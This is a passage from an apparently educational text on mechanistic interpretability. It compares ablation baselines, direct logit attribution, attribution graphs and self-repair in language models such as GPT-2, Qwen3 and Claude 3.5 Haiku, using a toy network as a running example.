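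The small network contains rough versions of both. E and A form an AND arrangement, since A can't write anything without E. When E is working, A and B are close to an OR. Removing A or B alone causes a drop of 1 point, but removing both causes a drop of 4.

An automated search for a circuit can go wrong here. Suppose a program removes components one at a time and permanently discards any whose removal lowers the score by less than 2 points. If it starts with A, the score drops by 1 point and it discards A. Removing B would now lower the score from 3 to 0, so it keeps B. If it starts with B, it discards B and keeps A. Either way, the resulting circuit has two components and scores 3 out of 4, but the order of the search alone determines whether it contains A or B alongside E.

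Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, argue that most methods for finding circuits miss OR connections because they rely on removal. They also add a third arrangement to AND and OR, called ADDER, in which each signal contributes independently. Their method searches by both removal and restoration. It labels a connection AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do.

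They tested these labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. Part of this agreement follows from how the labels were assigned, since a connection gets the OR label only if removing it alone did not seem to matter. The comparison between one and two removals is better evidence because it was not used to assign the labels. The labels also depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size, since otherwise an ADDER connection can be mislabeled.

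Real components may not fit any of the three types. A and B together produce 4 points, more than the 3 that a pure OR would give and less than the 6 of an ADDER. Removing more components can even do less damage. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while removing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.75. The other heads helped the model choose the right name when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong one when the circuit was removed.

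### What to put in the component's place

So far, we have treated a missing component as one whose output is zero, but other baselines are possible. The choice of baseline can matter as much as Jane's choice of town did to the explanation of her height.

Suppose that E writes the same signal into the residual stream on every prompt, while A adds 3 to Mary's logit minus John's when the right answer is Mary and −3 when it is John. Half the prompts are of each kind. We run a prompt where Mary is right and replace one component. When we replace A, we hold B's output at 1 so that the backup can't respond to the change.

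| Replacement value | Points lost by replacing E | Points lost by replacing A |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 3 |
| Average over all prompts | 0 | 3 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0 | 0 or 6 |
| Value from a matched prompt where John is right | 0 | 6 |
| Best constant | 0 | 3 |

E measures as either the most important component in the network or completely irrelevant, depending on the baseline. Both results are correct, because the model relies on E's signal but that signal never varies.

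**Zero.** Someone who sets a component to zero wants to know how the model manages with nothing from that component at all. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

output on this prompt = average output + deviation on this prompt

Zeroing a component's output removes both its average and its deviation from that average, while replacing the output with its average removes only the deviation. Zeroing can mislead because zero has no special meaning inside most networks. If a component's output always lies near 50, later layers have never received a zero from it. They may produce nonsense when they do, and the researcher will count that nonsense as evidence of the component's importance.

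**Using an average as the baseline** measures how much the model depends on variation in the component's output between prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this preserves whatever is constant across the prompts. Researchers can therefore study how a model chooses a name without also measuring its general processing of grammar. But the average depends on which prompts they include, and it may be a value that the component never produces. For example, A's average is 0, although it always writes either 3 or −3.

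Resampling replaces a component's value with the one it produces on a randomly chosen prompt. The component really does produce that value, but it may not fit with the rest of the run. When A's value comes from a prompt where John is right, A supports John instead of Mary, so the model loses 6 points, twice what A was contributing. Averaging over many random prompts brings the loss back to 3, but that figure combines runs where nothing changed with runs where A supported the wrong name.

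Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a **matched contrasting prompt** as the baseline in most situations, because it lets the researcher choose which fact to vary. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds components that respond differently to the two names. Patching with only this pair misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that detect that the answer should be a country.

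Small changes to the contrast can therefore make whole groups of components drop out of the results. Some GPT-2 heads, for example, detect a repeated name. If the altered prompt contains three different names, no name is repeated, and patching these heads harms the model's performance a lot. If the altered prompt only swaps the two names, one of them is still repeated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that with the swapped names, all four of the circuit's Induction Heads, which help detect the repetition, fell out of the top 26 by removal effect. One of them had ranked second with the three different names.

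The contrast also affects how closely removal and restoration agree. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how the two measures ranked the heads, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differed by making one word singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the Mary and John sentences, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was only 0.15. Their mathematics shows that the two measures disagree when both the component and the rest of the model change a lot between the prompts, and later layers respond to the combination in a way that isn't a simple sum. The measures therefore agree under a very close contrast partly because less changes in the model.

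### The least harmful constant

The 6 points that A loses under a contrasting prompt combine two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. In deletion, the model loses the information the component carried about this input. In spoofing, the replacement inserts misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state unlike any that occurred in training. If we count the move from 3 to 0 as deletion and the move from 0 to −3 as spoofing, each accounts for half of the 6 points.

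Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They ask how well the model could have done without the component, and propose the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(model with C = a, normal model)

The loss L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the normal model's. No formula gives a* directly, so the search for it starts from the component's average, which is adjusted step by step to lower L.

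They also prove that a* gives the lowest average loss of any replacement that carries no information about the input. By definition, no fixed value does better than a*. If the replacement is random and chosen independently of the input, its average loss is a weighted average of the losses from fixed values, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. The result covers zero, the overall average and a value from a random prompt, but not a value from a matched contrasting prompt, because that value still carries information about whatever the two prompts share.

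On the Mary and John task, for the median component of GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation, which substitutes the best constant, was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from the average and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss from the other three methods to spoofing, because the best constant provides no more information than they do and yet does less damage. If they are right, zeroing a typical component in this task mostly measures how much the zero disrupts the rest of the model. Optimal ablation also gave the ranking closest to that from matched contrasting prompts, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

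Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may not eliminate spoofing, since every possible value of a component might carry some information to the later layers. The constant is also fitted to a set of prompts, so it can capture part of the task. If Mary were the right answer in nine prompts out of ten, the best constant for A would make the model more likely to answer Mary, and A would look less important than it is. For E, the best constant is the signal it always writes, so the loss is zero. That correctly answers Li and Janson's question about information, but it is a poor guide to the effect of deleting E.

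*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions, even patching, which uses real activations, push a model's internal states outside their natural range. Some published experiments have multiplied values by as much as 15. Some of these departures are harmless, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to separate them from the harmful ones by testing detectors on cases where the correct verdict is known.

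### Twelve neurons and ten capitals

Component E in the made-up network is vital but does not depend on the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons in a real model that behave in much the same way.

Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He measured the logit difference between the correct letter and the other one, which he calls the margin. He picked 12 neurons from two layers, mostly by how much the margin seemed to depend on them when he set them to zero. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

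Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The effects of the chosen neurons were almost perfectly additive and carried over to rephrased questions. When Yavuz zeroed the same group on ten new questions, the margin fell by 24%. On their own, these results would have made a good case for calling these the model's capital-city neurons.

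He then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions, and the margin hardly changed, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. Using averages over other questions had no effect either. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. They had a typical size of about 2.5 and typically differed from their average by only about 0.12.

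So the answer depended on the neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything about Paris. They may support the two-option format, or something more general. The comparison with random neurons only showed that the chosen neurons mattered more than most. Yavuz needed values from other questions to show that they didn't matter to the choice of capital.

This is a small study, with one small model, twenty questions and one random group per question. Choosing neurons by zeroing them also favours those with a large, steady output, so we can't infer from the result how common such neurons are. In the paper's second study, on questions that need two facts, values from other questions did disrupt the answer. But one clear case is enough to show that a large effect, a random control and success on new questions, even together, are not evidence that a component carries the information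 in an answer.

### How much the choice changes results

In 2023, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that conclusions from patching depended on how researchers altered the input and which output measure they used. The next year, Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. When they varied the method on existing circuits, scores for how well a circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour often changed a great deal. They concluded that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

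More recent work suggests that broad conclusions often survive a change of baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They zeroed the heads and MLP layers that recurred in a task's circuit, and on most tasks this hurt accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size and type. However, zeroing a different task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as zeroing the task's own. Both results held when they used averages instead of zeros. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares zeros, averages and swapped values on factual recall, and ranks the first MLP layer highest under all three. These claims are coarse, though, since the second study chose among only 24 groups of components, and it is much easier to pick out one layer than one neuron.

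Results vary more for smaller components, such as individual attention heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, scores for selected sets of heads were less stable when heads were replaced with zeros than with averages. In *Thinking Sparks!*, however, averages were the less useful baseline. Replacing heads with their averages barely distinguished one group of heads from another in a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, so the main experiments used zeros. This could mean that the heads matter mainly for the constant part of their output, or just that the test was too weak. The choice of replacement values also affects methods for predicting which components matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) finds that some gradient-based methods did well when the values came from another input and much worse when they were zeros,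 although its own method did well on both.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers a simple explanation for some of this variation. The study removed the units most associated with various points of grammar, first by setting their activations to zero and then by setting them to their averages, and compared the drops in performance. The correlation between the two sets of results was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with the highest correlations, the average activations were very close to zero, so the two methods made nearly the same change. In GPT-2, the averages were often further from zero.

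In the first group of models, getting similar results from replacing a component's output with zero and with its average is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the two values are nearly the same. A better check is to record the component's output over a range of prompts before removing it. If the average is far from zero and the output hardly varies, as with Yavuz's neurons, zeroing the component and resampling it will measure very different things.

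## Measuring what a component adds to the output

A researcher can measure a component's contribution from the normal run alone, whereas ablation and patching need a second run and a value to replace the component's output. The final residual stream is the sum of what the components wrote to it. If the last step from the stream to the logits were exactly linear, it could be applied to each component's output separately to get that component's share of the logits, and the shares would add up to the model's logits.

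Researchers call the method based on this idea direct logit attribution. A token's logit is the dot product of the final stream and that token's weights, which means multiplying each number in the stream by the matching weight and adding up the results. Let x be the final stream and u the weights for a token. Then

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = u(Mary) · x − u(John) · x = d · x, where d = u(Mary) − u(John)

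The stream x is the token's initial numbers plus the output of every component, so d · x splits into one term for each of them:

contribution of component C = d · (output of C)

We can think of d as a direction in the space of possible streams. The dot product measures how far a component pushes the stream in that direction. A component can write large numbers and still contribute nothing if it pushes at right angles to d. Suppose the stream in the small network is two numbers wide and d = (1, 0), so that only the first number affects the choice between Mary and John.

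| Component | Adds to the stream | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler E | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Primary A | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Backup B | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Sum | (4, 4) | 4 |

A supplied 75% of the score, B 25% and E none. These contributions add up to the score of 4, whereas the removal effects added up to 6. E contributed nothing because only A and B can use the numbers it writes, even though those numbers are larger than A's.

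Some researchers use the weights for one token instead of the difference between two tokens' weights, as in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). This method credits even a component that raises every logit equally, which doesn't change any probability.

Because an attention head mixes information from several tokens, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits the head's contribution further, into one part for each token. If A gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.75, and copying from "Mary" at full weight would add 4 points, then "Mary" contributes 0.75 × 4 = 3 points through A.

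### Dividing by the size of the stream

Normalisation complicates this arithmetic. Before computing logits, many models divide the stream by its root mean square, ρ, which is the square root of the average of its squared numbers. They also multiply each number by a learned constant, which we can fold into d. The contribution then becomes

contribution of component C = d · (output of C) / ρ

where ρ is the value from the normal run. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used this formula to split a model's preference between two answers among all its heads and MLP layers. The shares added up to the model's own figure with an average error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. (A nat is the same as one point of logit difference.) In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the shares overshoot a logit difference of 4.31 by 0.04.

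Normalisation can still cause problems despite the close match. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains, treating ρ as a constant leaves the result of the run unchanged, because the model did divide by that number. But ρ depends on every component, so removing one would change the divisor for all the others. The shares therefore accurately describe how this run's total was made up, but only approximate what would happen without one of the components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) adds that a common shortcut for estimating a head's direct effect is biased for heads in early layers.

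Two made-up cases show how far the account and the guide can diverge. In both, the stream starts at (4, 4), so ρ is 4 and the logit difference is 4/4 = 1. If a component adds (2, 2), the stream becomes (6, 6) and ρ becomes 6. The difference is still 1, but the formula assigns the component a contribution of 2/6, or a third of the total. If the component instead adds (0, 4), the stream becomes (4, 8), ρ rises to about 6.3 and the difference falls to about 0.63, but the formula assigns the component a contribution of zero.

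*READ* (2026), which attributes the outputs of a video classifier, treats the first of these cases as an error, on the grounds that a part that only rescales the stream should get no credit. In its model, 32–44% of the weights' direction had no effect on the normalised logit. Correcting for this only at the end of the run isn't enough, because a typical block of layers moved the stream by 24% of its length and the first block moved it by 97%. *READ* therefore averages the logit's sensitivity over each block's update. Treating the first case as an error assumes that credit should follow difference-making. The component that added (2, 2) did supply a third of the final number and, like Holmes, it supplied something that would have been there anyway.

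### Shares below zero

Contributions can be negative, so a component that supplies nearly all of the total may not be the only one with a sizeable effect. Gao and Gao gave their models a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" for one class of sentence and "bar" for the other, and then a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, the correct label beat the other by 0.68 nats on average. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 of this, heads in the nine layers before them contributed 0.14, and late MLP layers contributed −0.11. The last six layers' heads therefore supplied 97% of the total. The earlier heads supplied another 21%, but the MLP layers cancelled most of that.

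Shares are harder to interpret when one component cancels another's output. Suppose we add two components to the small network. C writes 2 points for Mary, and D reads C's output and writes −2. The score is still 4, but C now has a share of 50% and D has a share of −50%. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, where some neurons and heads appear to clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what is already there. If C wrote its 2 points for a middle layer to use, and D then removed them, none of those points reached the output. We could also count C and D as one unit that contributes nothing. The arithmetic is correct either way, so a component's share depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. For example, an MLP layer with a contribution of zero may contain neurons with large contributions that cancel.

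A component can lower the correct answer's logit without being faulty. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B, which they call brakes, that lower the logit of whichever label appeared most recently. Removing 24 of them raised the correct label's lead by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads from the same layers, but it also left the model biased towards the last label in the prompt. Because the brakes lower the most recent label, they reduce the correct answer's lead when it came last and increase it when a wrong label did. They are therefore better described as lowering the most recent label than as lowering the correct answer, which they do only on some prompts.

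### Heads that supply the answer without writing it

Logits give A and B the common unit that Sober asked for, and they work even for C and D, because a contribution can be negative. But they don't measure what E does, so a researcher who ranked the original three components by contribution would put E last.

Something similar happens in Qwen3-4B with the heads that Gao and Gao call readers, which attend from the new sentence to the labels of similar sentences and copy those labels. When the researchers flipped the class in the prompt, the correct label's lead fell by 1.33 nats, and the readers wrote only 0.36 nats of that change, or 27%. In a separate experiment, they used prompts where changing one example sentence to the other class lowered the lead by 1.80 nats. Copying the outputs of just twenty readers from the changed prompt into the normal run lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60% as much.

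The readers affect the output more than their own writing accounts for, because later components use what they copy. When Gao and Gao stopped attention heads and MLPs in the last six layers from responding to the swapped outputs, the drop shrank from 1.08 to 0.39. About a third of the readers' effect therefore went straight to the logits, and other components passed on the rest. Gao and Gao say that direct accounting assigns each nat to the last component that wrote it, while patching assigns it to its source. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, blocking the late layers did not reduce the readers' effect at all, so how much the same kind of head depends on later components can differ between models.

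Components can also act as E does, by changing where later heads attend. Elhage and colleagues distinguish this from changing what information a head moves, and show that it makes much more complex attention patterns possible. Gao and Gao found an example, a signal that indicates whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. Without the signal, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt, where there is no label to copy. Gao and Gao disabled the heads that detect repeats and added the signal artificially to prompts with no repeated labels. One reader's attention to the first position fell from 0.91 to 0.37, and the correct label's lead rose by 0.58 nats. When they withheld the signal from only the part of the twenty readers that determines where they attend, the lead rose by 0.43 nats. So about a quarter of the signal's effect came from redirecting those readers, and any points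 that resulted would be credited to other components.

Components aren't interchangeable even when their contributions are measured in the same units. Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty reader heads, which lowered the lead by 0.89 nats, and then multiplied the outputs of the remaining three by four. The lead was still 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse. They concluded that the other heads carry information that these three lack.

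### Tracing contributions back through the model

We could give E credit by dividing A's output among the things that produced it, just as we divided the score among A and B. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) does this with attribution graphs, which trace an output back through a model to the words of the prompt.

The main obstacle is that the outputs of neurons and attention heads aren't proportional to their inputs. If a neuron turns negative values into zero, for example, there is no simple way to divide its output among its inputs. To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce those layers' outputs. It is made of features, which work like neurons except that few are active at once and people can more often say what each responds to. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can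 add to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones.

The replacement model is the original model with this substitute in place. For a given prompt, the researchers run the original model, record its attention weights and the numbers it divides by in normalisation, and hold these fixed. They then add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the original output and the substitute's. The result matches the original model exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to a single input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

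With everything else held fixed, one feature's effect on another is a simple product:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The input to t is the sum of these contributions, which come from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. If the sum is above t's threshold, t becomes active. This is direct logit attribution applied to a feature's input instead of a logit, and researchers can repeat it for every feature until they reach the prompt.

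In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path leads from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that make sports in general more likely as the answer. Another leads from "Michael Jordan" to features that make basketball more likely and football less likely. When the researchers suppressed either group, the logit for "basketball" changed a lot but the other group changed much less, as the researchers would expect if the two paths ran in parallel.

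We can draw such a graph for the small network if we suppose that A and B are features that add up their inputs. A receives 3 from E. B receives 3 from E and −2 from A, for a total of 1.

| From | To | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| E | A | 3 |
| E | B | 3 |
| A | B | −2 |
| A | score | 3 |
| B | score | 1 |

The paths from E to the score add 3 points through A, 3 through B, and −2 through A and then B, for a total of 4. E contributes all 4 points indirectly. A's paths add up to 1, because A adds 3 points directly but lowers B's contribution by 2.

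Ameisen and colleagues' influence score would hide this loss. To decide which parts of a graph to keep, they drop the minus signs and rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1. A then supplies 3/4 of the output score directly. B supplies the other 1/4, and A supplies 2/5 of B's input, so A's influence is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85. This method is a reasonable way to avoid discarding something important, but the result doesn't mean that A deserves 85% of the credit.

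In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making these graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, have since replicated and extended the work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes images as well as text.

### What the exact sums leave out

Because the method holds attention weights fixed, an attribution graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Suppose A and B are attention heads, and E works by raising A's attention to "Mary" from 0 to 0.75 and doing something similar for B. The graph would treat the 0.75 as given and trace A's points back to the word "Mary", so E would get no credit. The outputs would be the same as before in every condition, so E's credit would fall from 4 points to 0 only because it acted by a different route.

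Ameisen and colleagues give real examples of this problem. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the reason the model attended to that word, which is presumably that "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

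The labelling task in Gao and Gao's study would probably cause the same trouble. When they changed one example sentence to the other class, the correct label's lead fell by 2.87 nats. Changing only the keys at the label tokens in the readers' layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. A token's keys are the numbers that determine how much attention it receives. A graph built with attention fixed would therefore trace the answer to the labels the model copied but miss most of the reason it copied them.

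The error terms leave another gap, because they feed into the graph but nothing in the graph explains them. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled letters and capitals, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

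The exact match with the original model is therefore no evidence that a graph is right. If a transcoder always output zero, the error terms would supply everything and the totals would still match. A graph's accuracy depends on how much of the answer comes through features and whether those features affect one another as the graph predicts.

### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from something other than errors. The replacement score is stricter and is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error. One of their example graphs scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

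*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how the choice of score can hide a failure. The study changed a fact stored in a model's weights but kept using the transcoder from before the change. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. The study attributes this difference to error terms absorbing what the old transcoder could no longer model.

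A tougher test is to run the replacement model without the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, using only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest transcoder, the replacement model gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of these prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but its prompts came from a narrow set of tasks, so the higher figure doesn't show that transcoders have improved by that much.

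Researchers can test a graph's connections by intervening on the model. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They warn that direct connections are almost bound to pass such tests when attention is held fixed, because the graph and the intervention use the same weights. A more informative test is whether effects continue through further steps as predicted. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the original model and its replacement pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the match got much worse over later layers. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which builds its graphs from a different kind of feature, finds that connections almost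 always have the right sign, but that their sizes become less accurate as conversations get longer.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no independent audit of whether attribution graphs are faithful to the models they describe. It also reports that features with similar example texts and similar favoured words can have different causal effects. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence of what a feature does.

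The features may not be the right units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested transcoders against a model's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons for each token. Transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. But after some light tuning, the neurons better preserved the model's final predictions, which suggests that part of what transcoders capture has no bearing on the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead breaks up the model's weights and reports better results than transcoders on three measures of sparsity, though its method had the advantage of training directly on the model's final output.

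Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, and that these features are the most likely to reappear when someone retrains the transcoder. In one set of 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and about 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons. Two researchers who train their own transcoders could therefore attribute the same answer to different features, and both sets of contributions would still add up exactly.

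## Backup components, and why the two measures disagree

In the small network, A contributes three times as much as B, but removing either one has the same effect, 1 point, because B writes more when A is missing.

Researchers call a response like B's self-repair. The term suggests more purpose than there is, since B doesn't detect any damage and simply writes less when A's output is in the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the size of the response as the gap between the two measures:

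self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed component's contribution

In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For A it is −1 − (−3) = 2, which is how much more B writes when A is removed.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues came across the first known case while checking whether they had missed any Name Movers. They suspected they might have, because most types of head in their Mary and John circuit came in several copies. They knocked out all three known Name Movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that affected the logits directly, found new ones, and named the top eight Backup Name Mover Heads.

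Before the knockout, only four of the eight heads behaved much like Name Movers. Two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes how these heads behave after the knockout.

The discovery also changed how Wang and colleagues tested their circuit. A circuit can match the full model and still leave out every backup, so they checked whether the two still matched after the same heads were removed from both. The circuit and the model still matched when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 points apart, or 87% of the normal logit difference.

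In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the handover on their own set of prompts. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the Name Movers again but froze the backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The freeze had cut the backups' contribution by 1.11, about twice that fall, so something else in the model must have made up the rest.

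### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit moved when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

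The researchers expected the removal effect to be at least as large as the contribution, because removing a layer takes away what it writes and may also break later layers. For most layers and prompts, the removal effect was smaller. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though a footnote admits that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows.

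Part of the gap also came from some late MLP layers that lower the logit of the top answer. They lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. Components C and D from the previous section behave the same way, with D cancelling the 2 points that C writes. If we remove C, D has nothing to cancel and the score stays at 4. C therefore has a contribution of 2 and a removal effect of 0, even though no other component has taken over its function.

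In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their proportions changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from MLP layers cancelling less. Both kinds of response also occur in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after a Name Mover knockout to two heads that normally lower the logits of the names they attend to, and reports that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. So a component whose contribution is larger than its removal effect doesn't necessarily have a substitute in the model.

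### Self-repair in ordinary text

Both of those studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens in ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data and removed individual heads by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and the same was true in other model families.

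The repair was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. For some heads with large contributions, what the head wrote had no clear relationship to what the model lost without it. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", fits the data.

They also estimate that possibly 30% of self-repair comes from normalisation. Suppose removing a head shrinks the stream a little, so that the model divides by a smaller number. If S is the normal divisor and S′ the new one, then

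change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 10 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The self-repair formula then gives 0.19, even though no other component has changed its output. In the Pythia models, only normalisation follows the last attention layer, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in that layer too.

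Rescaling matters less when the number to explain is small. The same 2% adds only 0.08 to a logit difference of 4. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their normal values, the removal effects of GPT-2's backup heads still grew about 80% as much, so rescaling doesn't explain most of that growth.

Nobody knows why models develop self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any single part. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would favor models that still work without them.

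### What testing one component at a time misses

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that cases like these are a predictable weakness of counterfactual tests. If two neurons form an OR arrangement, in which either signal is enough to produce the output, someone who removes one neuron at a time may conclude that neither is a cause. The two neurons can have different functions. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political ones, and on a narrow set of prompts about countries, either would be enough.

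He also argues that dependence doesn't always carry along a chain, as in Hall's story of Billy running to stop Suzy and tripping. C and D form a chain like this. D's output depends on C and the score depends on D, but removing C leaves the score unchanged. Mueller thinks such chains are common in neural networks, because there are usually many paths between two components. Dependence carries through reliably only if every path between the two ends of the chain passes through the middle component.

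If this is right, a method that keeps only components with an effect on the final output will leave gaps in its explanations. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, where an earlier study had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists but nothing that fed into it. When he reran the method with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer, it found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. It also picked up features for numbers inside citations, which illustrates a drawback of the approach, since a graph that keeps every local dependency soon becomes too big to understand.

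A network's effects come in degrees, so a redundant component may still show a small effect. Mueller answers that researchers usually apply a cutoff and report a list of components, which reduces each effect to a yes or no. He also concedes that when several components push a model the same way, each usually adds something measurable. When he wrote, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, only preemption.

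He expects preemption to be easier to deal with, since researchers can remove the components they already know about and look again. Gong and colleagues do this systematically by measuring each head's removal effect twice, once in the normal model and once with a chosen set of primary heads removed. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the small network, with A as the primary, B's removal effect grows from 1 to 3 and E's shrinks from 4 to 3. The method therefore ranks B, the backup, above E, which was already important in the normal model.

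Some backups are impossible to find without the second measurement. If B wrote nothing while A was working, its output and its removal effect would both be zero, just like those of a component that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on one component at a time in the normal model can always distinguish these two kinds of component.

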